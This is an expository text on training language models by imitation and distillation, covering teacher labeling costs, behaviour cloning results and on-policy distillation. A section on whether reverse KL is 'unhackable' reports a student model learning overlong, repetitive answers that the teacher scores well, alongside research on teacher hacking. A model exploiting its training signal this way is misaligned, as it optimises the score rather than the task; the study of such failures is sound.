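A *verbal judgement* is a grade, a choice between two attempts or a comment on what went wrong. It requires only text, and usually little of it. But a comment such as "the edit in turn 12 broke the parser" doesn't give the correct edit, and a grade for a whole run gives even less information. Training on judgements usually requires turning them into a reward, which brings back reinforcement learning's problem of working out which turn deserved the credit.

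### Forty turns at 2026 prices

Suppose a student agent takes 40 turns to fix a bug, and the record grows by 1,500 tokens before each one, counting the task description as part of the first 1,500. DAgger asks the teacher what it would do at every turn. Each request has to include the record so far, so the teacher reads 1,500 tokens at the first turn, 3,000 at the second and 60,000 at the last:

$$1{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 40) = 1{,}500 \times 820 = 1{,}230{,}000$$

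Scoring the finished transcript requires reading it once, which is 60,000 tokens without the student's last action. For $n$ turns, step-by-step labeling requires reading $(n+1)/2$ times as many tokens as scoring, or 20.5 times as many here. Doubling the run from 40 to 80 turns doubles the number of tokens read for scoring but roughly quadruples the number read for step-by-step labels.

*Prompt caching* removes most of this difference. The provider stores its processing of the text it has already read and charges much less to reuse it. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) gives the cost of a run as

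$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} N_{\text{uncached}} + p_{\text{cache}} N_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}}$$

where each $N$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ the price of one. In the example, only 60,000 of the 1.23 million input tokens are new, and the other 1.17 million are repeats. Anthropic's *Pricing* adds a surcharge for storing text, which makes the first reading cost 1.25 times the usual input price if the store lasts five minutes. For Fable 5.2 that comes to 10 dollars per million tokens, while TecAdmin puts each repeat reading at 20 cents per million. The new text then costs 60 cents and the repeats 23 cents, against 9.84 dollars for reading everything at full price.

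The table shows the same calculation for four models, assuming the teacher writes 500 tokens per answer. Amounts are in dollars for the whole run.

| Teacher | Reading at every turn, no caching | Reading at every turn, with caching | Writing 40 answers | Reading the finished transcript once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.92 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
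| GPT-6 Luna | 0.123 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.172 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The DeepSeek row uses the April 2026 launch prices that Woolf lists, with no surcharge for storing text. The last column gives the price of a verbal judgement, excluding the few tokens of the judgement itself. A score would cost the same if the provider sold scores at the ordinary input price.

With Fable 5.2, caching cuts the full cost of 40 labels from 10.64 to 1.63 dollars. Woolf puts cache reads at 96 to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens, and infers that September's 75% cut in the price of cache reads made Fable about 70 to 75% cheaper to use. In this example the cut lowers the total by only 30%, because repeated text is 95% of the input tokens but 40% of the bill at the older prices. Longer runs come closer to Woolf's figure. At Fable 5.2's prices, the repeated text costs more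 than the new text after about 100 turns.

Caching also constrains training. If the student's tests take longer than five minutes to run, the stored text expires before the next question. Storing the text for an hour doubles the price of the first reading, whereas storing it for five minutes adds a quarter. When the student acts alone, as in DAgger with $\beta = 0$, the labels can wait until the run is over, so the developer can send all 40 questions as a batch, for which Anthropic charges half price. This isn't possible if the teacher takes some of the turns.

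A single request for all 40 corrections, sent with the finished transcript, may be simpler, but it would show the teacher what happened after each turn. The teacher's corrections could then rely on information the student didn't have at the time.

Step-by-step labels cost about as much as ordinary demonstrations here, because to produce a run for cloning, the teacher also has to work through some 40 turns and read the growing record at each one. AggreVaTe costs more. If the teacher takes over halfway and finishes the task, it reads 915,000 tokens to produce a single cost label.

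The most doubtful assumption is that each answer takes 500 tokens. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and users can't switch this off. Providers generally bill reasoning as output, so 2,000 tokens of it per turn would add $3.20 and become the largest cost.

### The same labels from a person

Suppose a programmer paid 100 dollars an hour needs three minutes to read the state of a bug fix and write the next step. Forty turns take two hours and cost 200 dollars. That is about 120 times Fable 5.2's 1.63 dollars, or about 40 times the model's cost if it also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn. At 20 dollars an hour, the programmer would still cost 8 to 25 times as much. The model is therefore much cheaper at either wage, though the comparison assumes that its answers are as good as the programmer's.

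Labeling twenty rounds of DAgger with 500 runs each would take the programmer 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, and cost 2 million dollars. The model's labels would cost about 16,000 dollars, or 48,000 with the reasoning. A developer could now consider the full DAgger procedure, but might still want to query the model less often to save money.

Human labels are cheap when a task needs only reflexes. The player who steered the kart for Ross and colleagues gave five labels a second, which at the same assumed wage comes to about half a cent each, less than the 4 cents that a turn of the bug fix costs with Fable 5.2. Language models save money on tasks where each answer would take a person minutes of thought.

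### What providers withhold and what they forbid

TecAdmin points out that none of the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released in November 2026 can be downloaded, so customers get only what the API returns. Fable 5.2's API returns text, which is enough for demonstrations and judgements but not for scores. A developer who needs token probabilities for scoring can run a model with open weights instead. Gundlach and colleagues put such models a few months to a year behind the frontier, so one drawback of this approach is a weaker teacher.

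Providers may also hold back the reasoning that leads to an answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A student model trained on the visible answers has to reach the same conclusions without seeing the steps, even though the customer has paid for those steps.

Other limits depend on the subject and the customer. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5.2, but only to organisations that it has verified. When a student model is learning security work, each request that the teacher refuses leaves a state without a label. Access to a closed teacher can also end. Anthropic's promise to keep Fable 5.2 available runs only until November 2027, whereas anyone who has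 downloaded a model can keep querying the same version for as long as they want.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is usually called *distillation*, and it includes the cloning of a language model described earlier. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic also strengthened the new models' technical safeguards against attempts to extract their abilities through distillation.

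In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, that is, trained on their outputs. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much a rival gains from such training. Settling the question would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on the stronger model's outputs.

For most developers, the practical question is whether the student they want to train competes with the teacher's owner. A general chatbot for sale clearly does, and a small model that sorts one company's support tickets probably doesn't. A coding agent might or might not, depending on the wording of the contract and whether the developer sells the agent.

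## Training on text written by a stronger model

Behaviour cloning was the first imitation method to benefit from cheap teachers, since it needs only their text.

### Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford trained LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions by imitating a teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, showed the teacher some of them as examples and asked for more. The teacher generated both the new instructions and the answers, so the student's starting states came from the teacher as well as the actions. The 52,000 demonstrations cost less than 500 dollars to generate, or about a cent each. Cloning them took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than 100 dollars.

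Five of the authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the teacher 89. But Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

### What the raters missed

Two months later, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined whether such students came close to their teachers. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 and 150 million tokens. Most of the text came from conversations that users had posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT. Around 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

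On automatic tests of general knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, however, the students did no better than their base models (the same models before imitation), and adding imitation data didn't help. The scores on Natural Questions, the Wikipedia test, also include students trained on data that matched the test.

| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
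| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 points of its 11-point lead over the 13B base model. Some of that gain may come from format, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and the targeted data taught the students to reply in a few words. Likewise, scores may have fallen after broad imitation partly because the answers became chattier. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests.

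The students copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge mainly from pretraining, which uses roughly 1,000 times as much text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. Thousands of demonstrations can teach a model to write lists, but a particular fact about Tanzania may appear in only one. Cloning can even do harm by training the student to guess confidently, because the log-loss rewards it for stating the teacher's facts even when it doesn't know them. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

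### Demonstrations that include the working

In January 2025 DeepSeek published much stronger evidence for cloning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and restarts, often after the word "wait".

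DeepSeek then used a more readable successor, R1, as the teacher and fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 examples for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the 7B student 55.5% and the 32B student 72.6%. The 32B student's base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that small models can carry out strategies they would struggle to discover by trial and error.

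These students did more than memorise old competition questions. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes their results on AIME 2026, which took place a year after DeepSeek released the models. The 7B student scored 43.1% and its base model 0.2%. A related 7B model that already followed instructions is probably a fairer baseline, and it scored 5.4%.

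Unlike Alpaca's data, the traces show the intermediate steps. If the problem is to multiply 17 by 24, a demonstration that contains only "408" requires the student to do the whole calculation before it writes anything. A trace that shows $17 \times 20 = 340$, $17 \times 4 = 68$ and $340 + 68 = 408$ breaks the calculation into predictions that are each easy to learn. The student can also use the same procedure on other numbers.

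Reasoning traces may also reduce the harm from covariate shift. A reasoning model, unlike Pomerleau's competent driver, often makes a mistake, identifies it and tries something else, so the student sees some examples of recovery. However, these are the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from the student's.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data, including one that tested how much the working matters. They took 12,000 traces and removed the passages of self-reflection, identified by phrases such as "but wait". Training on the edited traces instead of the originals lowered the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and programming from 51.4 to 26.3, and the AIME 2024 score from 34% to 5%. But the edits also shortened the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, so they removed most of the working along with the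 self-reflection.

*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) studies a teacher whose final responses are visible but whose reasoning is treated as hidden. A separately trained model reconstructs a plausible reasoning trace from each response. Students learned more from the reconstructed traces than from the final responses alone. Withholding a model's reasoning thus makes the model harder to imitate, but students can still benefit from its answers.

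### Five times the data for ten more points

Guha and colleagues used their findings to build OpenThoughts-3, a set of 1.2 million traces from the teacher model QwQ-32B. About 850,000 of the traces cover mathematics, 250,000 programming and 100,000 science. Training a 7B student to imitate these traces raised its score from 15% to 69% on AIME 2024 and from 8% to 53% on AIME 2025, a test the team had set aside while designing the dataset.

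Thinking Machines trained a different student, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 400,000 prompts from the same collection and reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data. Extending that line, the company estimated that 70% would take about 2 million prompts. Those two points imply

$$\text{score}(N) \approx 60 + 10\,\frac{\ln(N/400{,}000)}{\ln 5}$$

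where $N$ is the number of prompts. Each doubling adds about 4.3 points, and reaching 80% would take 10 million prompts. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it eventually passes 100%, but it shows how quickly demonstrations lose value. The first 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60%, and the next 1.6 million would add only 10 points.

Writing the demonstrations also takes more computation than learning from them. Thinking Machines estimated that the teacher used $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to write the 400,000 answers, and that training the student used $3.8 \times 10^{20}$.

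### Keeping only the correct answers

Developers can check demonstrations on mathematics problems with known answers and discard those that get the answer wrong. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DeepSeek trained its student models only on correct solutions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that the datasets other groups built to reproduce those students typically included validated traces.

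Filtering changes the policy that the student imitates. If $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, the solutions that survive follow

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{P(\text{correct} \mid x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A teacher that solves a problem on one attempt in four supplies a correct demonstration after four attempts on average, and the student sees only that one. In principle, the student could therefore become more reliable than its teacher. This is cloning with a little reinforcement learning added, since a reward now decides which rollouts count.

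The filter also changes the mix of problems in the training data. Suppose the teacher writes ten solutions to an easy problem that it solves 90% of the time and ten to a hard one that it solves 10% of the time. About nine solutions to the easy problem pass the filter, but only about one to the hard problem does, so the student gets little practice where it most needs help. The filter also discards long traces with wrong final answers, though these may contain many sound steps.

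The benefit of filtering answers for correctness is uncertain in practice. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 mathematics answers and trained students on half of them. The average mathematics score was 61.4 when a GPT model checked the answers to select the half, and 64.8 when the half was selected at random. With an earlier dataset, verification lowered a 7B student's overall average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. Developers in 2025 could filter for correctness in a way that had not been possible for open-ended chat in 2023, but these results make it unlikely that filtering explains most of the improvement.

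The choice of teacher mattered more. Training on mathematics traces from QwQ-32B gave an average mathematics score of 71.6, compared with 64.8 for traces from R1, even though R1 itself beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on a graduate-level science test and by 23 on an engineering entrance exam. A developer can't assume that the strongest or most expensive model will write the best demonstrations.

### How far cloning goes in 2026

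In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 448,000 examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The student scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes cloning alone as competitive for smaller models.

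Yan and colleagues treat cloning as an attempt to match the teacher's whole distribution of answers. The *forward KL divergence* measures how far the student is from that goal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the student. The second, with its minus sign, is the student's average log-loss on answers drawn from the teacher, so lowering the log-loss on sampled demonstrations also lowers the divergence. But one sample per problem poorly represents the range of answers the teacher might write. This may be why Guha and colleagues did about as well by collecting 16 answers to each question as by using more questions.

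The Alibaba group varied the *temperature* setting. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. Each row of the table describes a student trained by plain cloning on mathematics answers.

| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at temperature 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
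| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |

More varied answers were harder to learn but produced better student models, and training on the more predictable answers first improved them further. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so several of these differences are smaller than a single question.

In the finished model's last training stage, the student began some of the answers and the teacher completed them, which is a step from pure cloning towards DAgger. Yan and colleagues also tried this stage separately with 7,700 such answers. It left the AIME 2024 score unchanged and raised the AIME 2025 score from 74.2 to 74.8, so ordinary demonstrations probably account for nearly all of the result.

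Covariate shift remained a problem. When a cloned student answered the questions it had been trained on, its answers were often more than one and a half times as long as the teacher's, and more often so on questions with long answers. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) lists this exposure bias among the known weaknesses of cloning reasoning traces, along with memorisation and sensitivity to poor data. On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by training the student on its own text.

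### How much of the 2023 conclusion survives

The finding that imitation improves only the tasks in the training data no longer holds in general. When Guha and colleagues trained a student only on QwQ-32B's programming traces, the student's average mathematics score rose from 46 to 59. But training only on the same teacher's mathematics traces lowered the average programming score from 17 to 11.

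Gudibande and colleagues also said in 2023 that closing the gap by imitation would take an enormous dataset, and later projects used far more text. If the average of 11,593 tokens per trace holds for all 1.2 million traces in OpenThoughts-3, the set contains about 14 billion tokens, over 90 times the largest amount tried in the 2023 paper. Generating that much text would cost about $7,000 at GPT-6 Luna's late-2026 price of 50 cents per million output tokens, or about $556,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40.

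Better base models still help, as the 2023 paper argued. After training on the same 100,000 traces from OpenThoughts-3, a Qwen student rose from 15% to 54% on AIME 2024, and a Llama student of similar size rose from about 5% to 37%. The Qwen model's lead grew from about 10 points to 17. But both students gained over 30 points, so the advice to improve base models instead of imitating no longer looks right for mathematics.

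The claim about knowledge has held up better. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists in many subjects, the OpenThoughts-3 student scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after, and more data brought no improvement. Scores this low are weak evidence, since guessing may account for much of them. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the same student rose from 25% to 54%. Longer reasoning can't give a model a fact it never learned, such as the capital of Tanzania, but it can help the model combine facts it already has, which would explain the GPQA gain without much new knowledge.

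## Scoring the student's own text: on-policy distillation

### Scheduled sampling, ImitKD, GKD and MiniLLM

Researchers tried to train text generators on their own output before they had a teacher that could correct it. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*, which replaces some of the earlier words in a training sentence with the model's own predictions. The target remains the next word of the original sentence, even where it no longer fits. For example, if the reference translation is "the cat sat down" and the student has begun "the black", the target is still the third word of the reference, so training pushes the student towards "the black sat". As Lin and colleagues point out, a fixed dataset can't supply a sensible target once the student's text differs from the text in the dataset.

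The ImitKD paper (2020) applies DAgger to translation, with a large neural network as the teacher. It first tests whether the teacher can recover when a small, fast student has begun the translation. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, the student scored 28.6 alone and the teacher 33.8. When the student began each sentence and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4.

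ImitKD differs from DAgger in two ways that save computation. Each training sentence comes either from the dataset or entirely from the student, so the teacher only has to predict the most likely next word at each position and never generates a translation during training. ImitKD also takes one training step on each small batch and then discards the batch, whereas DAgger keeps it.

On a German-English dataset of about 170,000 sentence pairs, a student that cloned the teacher's translations scored 33.0, and one trained with ImitKD scored 34.1. Using the teacher's whole distribution over next words instead of its top choice raised this to 34.8, slightly above the teacher's own 34.4. But much of the improvement came from the fuller distributions, which gave 34.2 even when the student trained only on the original human translations. On an English-German dataset of 4.5 million pairs, basic ImitKD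 scored 24.6 and cloning 24.9. Training on the student's own sentences helped most when data was scarce and the sentences were long.

Two papers brought the idea to general language models in 2023. GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation), by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the developer choose separately how much of the training text the student writes and which formula measures the difference between the student and the teacher. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, scores whole answers, so an early token's score partly reflects the problems it causes later. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, MiniLLM's student soon learned to write repetitive, short or meaningless answers unless the method mixed in some text from the teacher or corrected for length.

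### One training step

The common current version drops MiniLLM's blame for later trouble and judges each token by itself. Thinking Machines describes a training step as follows.

1. The student answers a prompt, and the program records the probability it gave each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens. For this to work, the two models need to divide text into the same tokens.
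3. Each token $y_t$ receives as its advantage the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, more strongly the larger the number.

The student then writes new answers with its updated policy, which is why the method is called "on-policy". Many RL programs already penalise the student for drifting from a reference model. Thinking Machines notes that replacing the reference model with the teacher can take one line of code.

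Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03. The advantage is $\log(0.03/0.6)$, or about $-3.0$, so the update pushes the token's probability down strongly. At another position, the student gives a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.7. The advantage is $\log(0.7/0.5)$, or about $+0.34$, so the update pushes that token's probability up slightly. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose in a given state, the advantage is never positive, so much of the training discourages tokens by different amounts.

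Thinking Machines shows the scores for a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher is a larger model that answers correctly, and each token's score depends on its probability under the teacher, given the text before it. The tokens that began the misleading phrases got bad scores. The wrong final answer wasn't penalised, because it was predictable from the student's reasoning.

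Because each token has its own score, training doesn't have to wait for the answer to end. Scoring one sampled token per position also seems to be enough. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) instead compared the student and teacher on the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens at every position. This barely improved accuracy, though training was smoother with 16 or more.

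### Forward and reverse KL

The average advantage in a state, with its sign reversed, is the *reverse KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

The forward divergence, which cloning minimises, weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability instead. The forward and reverse divergences both reach zero at the same policy if the student can match the teacher exactly, but otherwise minimising them leads to different compromises.

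Suppose the teacher is a driver who, at a fork, goes left 49.5% of the time, right 49.5% of the time, and straight into the divider 1% of the time. One student chooses each option a third of the time. Another goes left 98% of the time and chooses each of the other two 1% of the time. Forward KL is lower for the first student (0.36 versus 1.59) because the second almost never turns right. Reverse KL is lower for the second (0.63 versus 0.91) because the first hits the divider a third of the time. A student trained on reverse KL will therefore tend to settle on one of the teacher's habits, which is usually desirable in a small model but makes its answers less varied.

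Reverse KL gives a weak training signal when the teacher favours a token the student would almost never choose. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and one in a million under the student. With a standard softmax, forward KL pushes that token's raw score up with a strength of about 0.9. Reverse KL scales its push by the student's own probability, which leaves about 0.00002, even if training compares the two models on every token in the vocabulary. If training scores only sampled tokens, the student would have to visit the state about a million times to choose the right token once and receive a score for it. Song and Zheng add that penalising a bad token doesn't help much either, because most of the probability it loses goes to alternatives the student already rated as likely.

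For this reason developers usually clone first, as Thinking Machines did when it trained an assistant on its internal documents. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly and scored 85% on a test of following instructions. Supervised training on a mix of documents and chat raised the document score to 36% but lowered the instruction-following score to 79%. The company then distilled on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. The original model had never seen the documents, so the facts must have come from the supervised stage.

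### Results against reinforcement learning and cloning

In their 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's researchers compared two ways to improve an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after cloning. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the score to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). On-policy distillation raised the same student's score from 55.0% to 74.4% and used 1,800 GPU hours. Song and Zheng note that the comparison leaves out the compute used to make the stronger teacher. Leaving it out is reasonable for a company that already has such a teacher, but not for one that must first train it by RL.

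Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with the student it had trained by cloning on 400,000 prompts, which scored 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on roughly 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. The student and teacher together used $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The company estimated that cloning would need 1.6 million more prompts to gain the same 10 points. That would take 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher first had to write the answers.

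That baseline is an extrapolation, since Thinking Machines never trained the cloned model. As a rough check, the OpenThoughts-3 student reached 69% with 1.2 million traces, where the extrapolated line predicts about 67%. If 1.2 million traces were enough for 70%, the saving would be about 5- to 15-fold. The two students started from different base models, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the advantage is real and perhaps smaller than the reported figure.

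In another test, Thinking Machines trained a model by RL for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation, because the student didn't have to repeat the search for a good policy.

On-policy distillation doesn't save computation in every setting. In pretraining, the alternative is to train the student to predict more text, which needs no teacher. Song and Zheng report that in the 2024 study MiniPLM, students trained with MiniLLM did worse than ordinarily trained students on the same computing budget, at all three sizes tested. Running the teacher used part of that budget, leaving less for training the student.

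A higher score might mean that the student can solve new problems, or only that it solves the same ones more reliably. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a teacher that other researchers had made from the same model by RL. On three years of AIME problems, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. When each model had 256 attempts per problem, the improvement disappeared. After extra sampling and checks by hand, the original student had solved 73 of the problems at least once, and the distilled student had solved 65, all of which the original had also solved.

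The gap between 73 and 65 means little because the original student had up to 1,024 attempts at the problems where it trailed. The lack of any newly solved problem is stronger evidence. But this teacher was developed from the student, so it may have had few abilities that the student lacked. Song and Zheng mention other comparisons in which the gain persisted or grew with more attempts.

### Several specialists, one student

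By 2026 several large models were trained partly by on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues name MiMo and GLM-5, and Cui and colleagues also cite work from DeepSeek and Kimi. Some developers now use it to merge specialist models into one. They train one copy of a model by RL for mathematics, another for programming and so on. A single student then answers prompts in all these subjects, and the specialist in each prompt's subject scores the answer.

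Song and Zheng describe three versions. DeepSeek-V4 learned from the full vocabulary distributions of more than ten specialists. Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from checkpoints from earlier stages of its own training that were still the best at a particular skill, to recover abilities that later stages had weakened. MiMo-V2-Flash added a reward for correct results to the specialists' scores.

A developer could instead average the specialists' weights, or run RL on all the tasks together. In a controlled comparison that Song and Zheng cite, the three approaches had similar average scores, but distillation preserved each specialist's gains more consistently, especially in following instructions. Distilling the specialists into one model took less than a fifth as much compute as RL in each domain, but with the compute for preparing the specialists included, the total was 14 to 19% higher than for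 RL.

Merging can also unbalance training across subjects. In the Open-MOPD project, instruction-following supplied about a fifth of the prompts but only 1% of the scored tokens, because answers about mathematics and code were much longer. Weighting the subjects by their share of tokens corrected this.

If several specialists score the same answer, the choice of KL matters again. For complete answers, forward KL pushes the student towards the ordinary average of the specialists' probabilities, and reverse KL pushes it towards their geometric average. If one specialist gives an answer a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.000002, the ordinary average is about 0.1, while the geometric average is about 0.0006 before rescaling. Under reverse KL, a single specialist can therefore nearly rule out an answer by giving it a very low probability.

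### Is the objective "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a student can't exploit it as it could a flawed reward, because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher. Training could still go wrong if the teacher assigns high probability to bad behaviour, or if the student learns to produce text that the teacher scores well but would rarely generate.

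Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) examined the first in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. In their experiments, a teacher model learned from an oracle model, which stood for the truth, and a student model learned from the teacher. This let them measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the truth. They defined *teacher hacking* as training that brings the student closer to the teacher but further from the truth.

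When the student trained for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers, its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. The rise didn't occur in the first one to three passes, or when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each pass. The problem was worse when the fixed set had fewer prompts and more answers to each. These results favour on-policy training, but they suggest the benefit comes from fresh and varied text, whichever model writes it. The main experiments also used forward KL, so they don't directly test the objective that Thinking Machines defended.

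Cui and colleagues found a case where reverse KL on fresh student text clearly failed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, a pairing that Li and colleagues had already found unstable, and limited each answer to 8,192 tokens. The table compares the models on AIME problems.

| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Answers that hit the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
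| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss looked as good as in a successful run. Even before training began, the teacher scored the student's overlong, repetitive answers highest, although it almost never generates such answers itself. This is probably because repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared ten times, both models assign a high probability to it appearing again, so its tokens add almost no penalty, while a real attempt at the problem is penalized at every awkward step.

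The result doesn't strictly contradict the "unhackable" claim, because a student with zero divergence over whole answers would hit the limit as rarely as the teacher does. But the training signal is an average over tokens. If the teacher hits the limit 2.1% of the time and the student 99.4%, the reverse KL between their whole answers must be at least 3.8. Averaged over 8,160 tokens, that can be as little as 0.0005 per token. A student can therefore match its teacher closely on the average token and still behave very differently over a whole answer.

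Cui and colleagues reduced the damage without changing the teacher. When they updated the student only on answers that stayed under the limit, average accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Cloning the teacher first also helped, because the student then wrote fewer bad answers for the scores to reinforce.

### Long answers, mismatched teachers and noisy scores

The method also relies on the teacher giving useful feedback on text it would not have written. Li and colleagues tested how long this lasts by cutting off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and having the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Answers this long may come disproportionately from problems where the student was already lost, so the decline could be slower on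 ordinary ones.

Training showed a similar pattern. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per answer gave the best results, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of its answers and then progressively earlier. In the terms of the 2011 analysis, the student had reached states from which even the teacher can't recover. This is a serious concern for software tasks, because an agent that works for 40 turns can easily write more than 16,000 tokens.

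A weak student has trouble much earlier. Li and colleagues used the same Qwen teacher and student that later collapsed for Cui and colleagues, but first trained the student to clone 200,000 of the teacher's answers. It then performed better throughout on-policy distillation, including at the end, than a student that had skipped cloning. Cloning made the student more like the teacher, so their most likely tokens overlapped more from the start of distillation.

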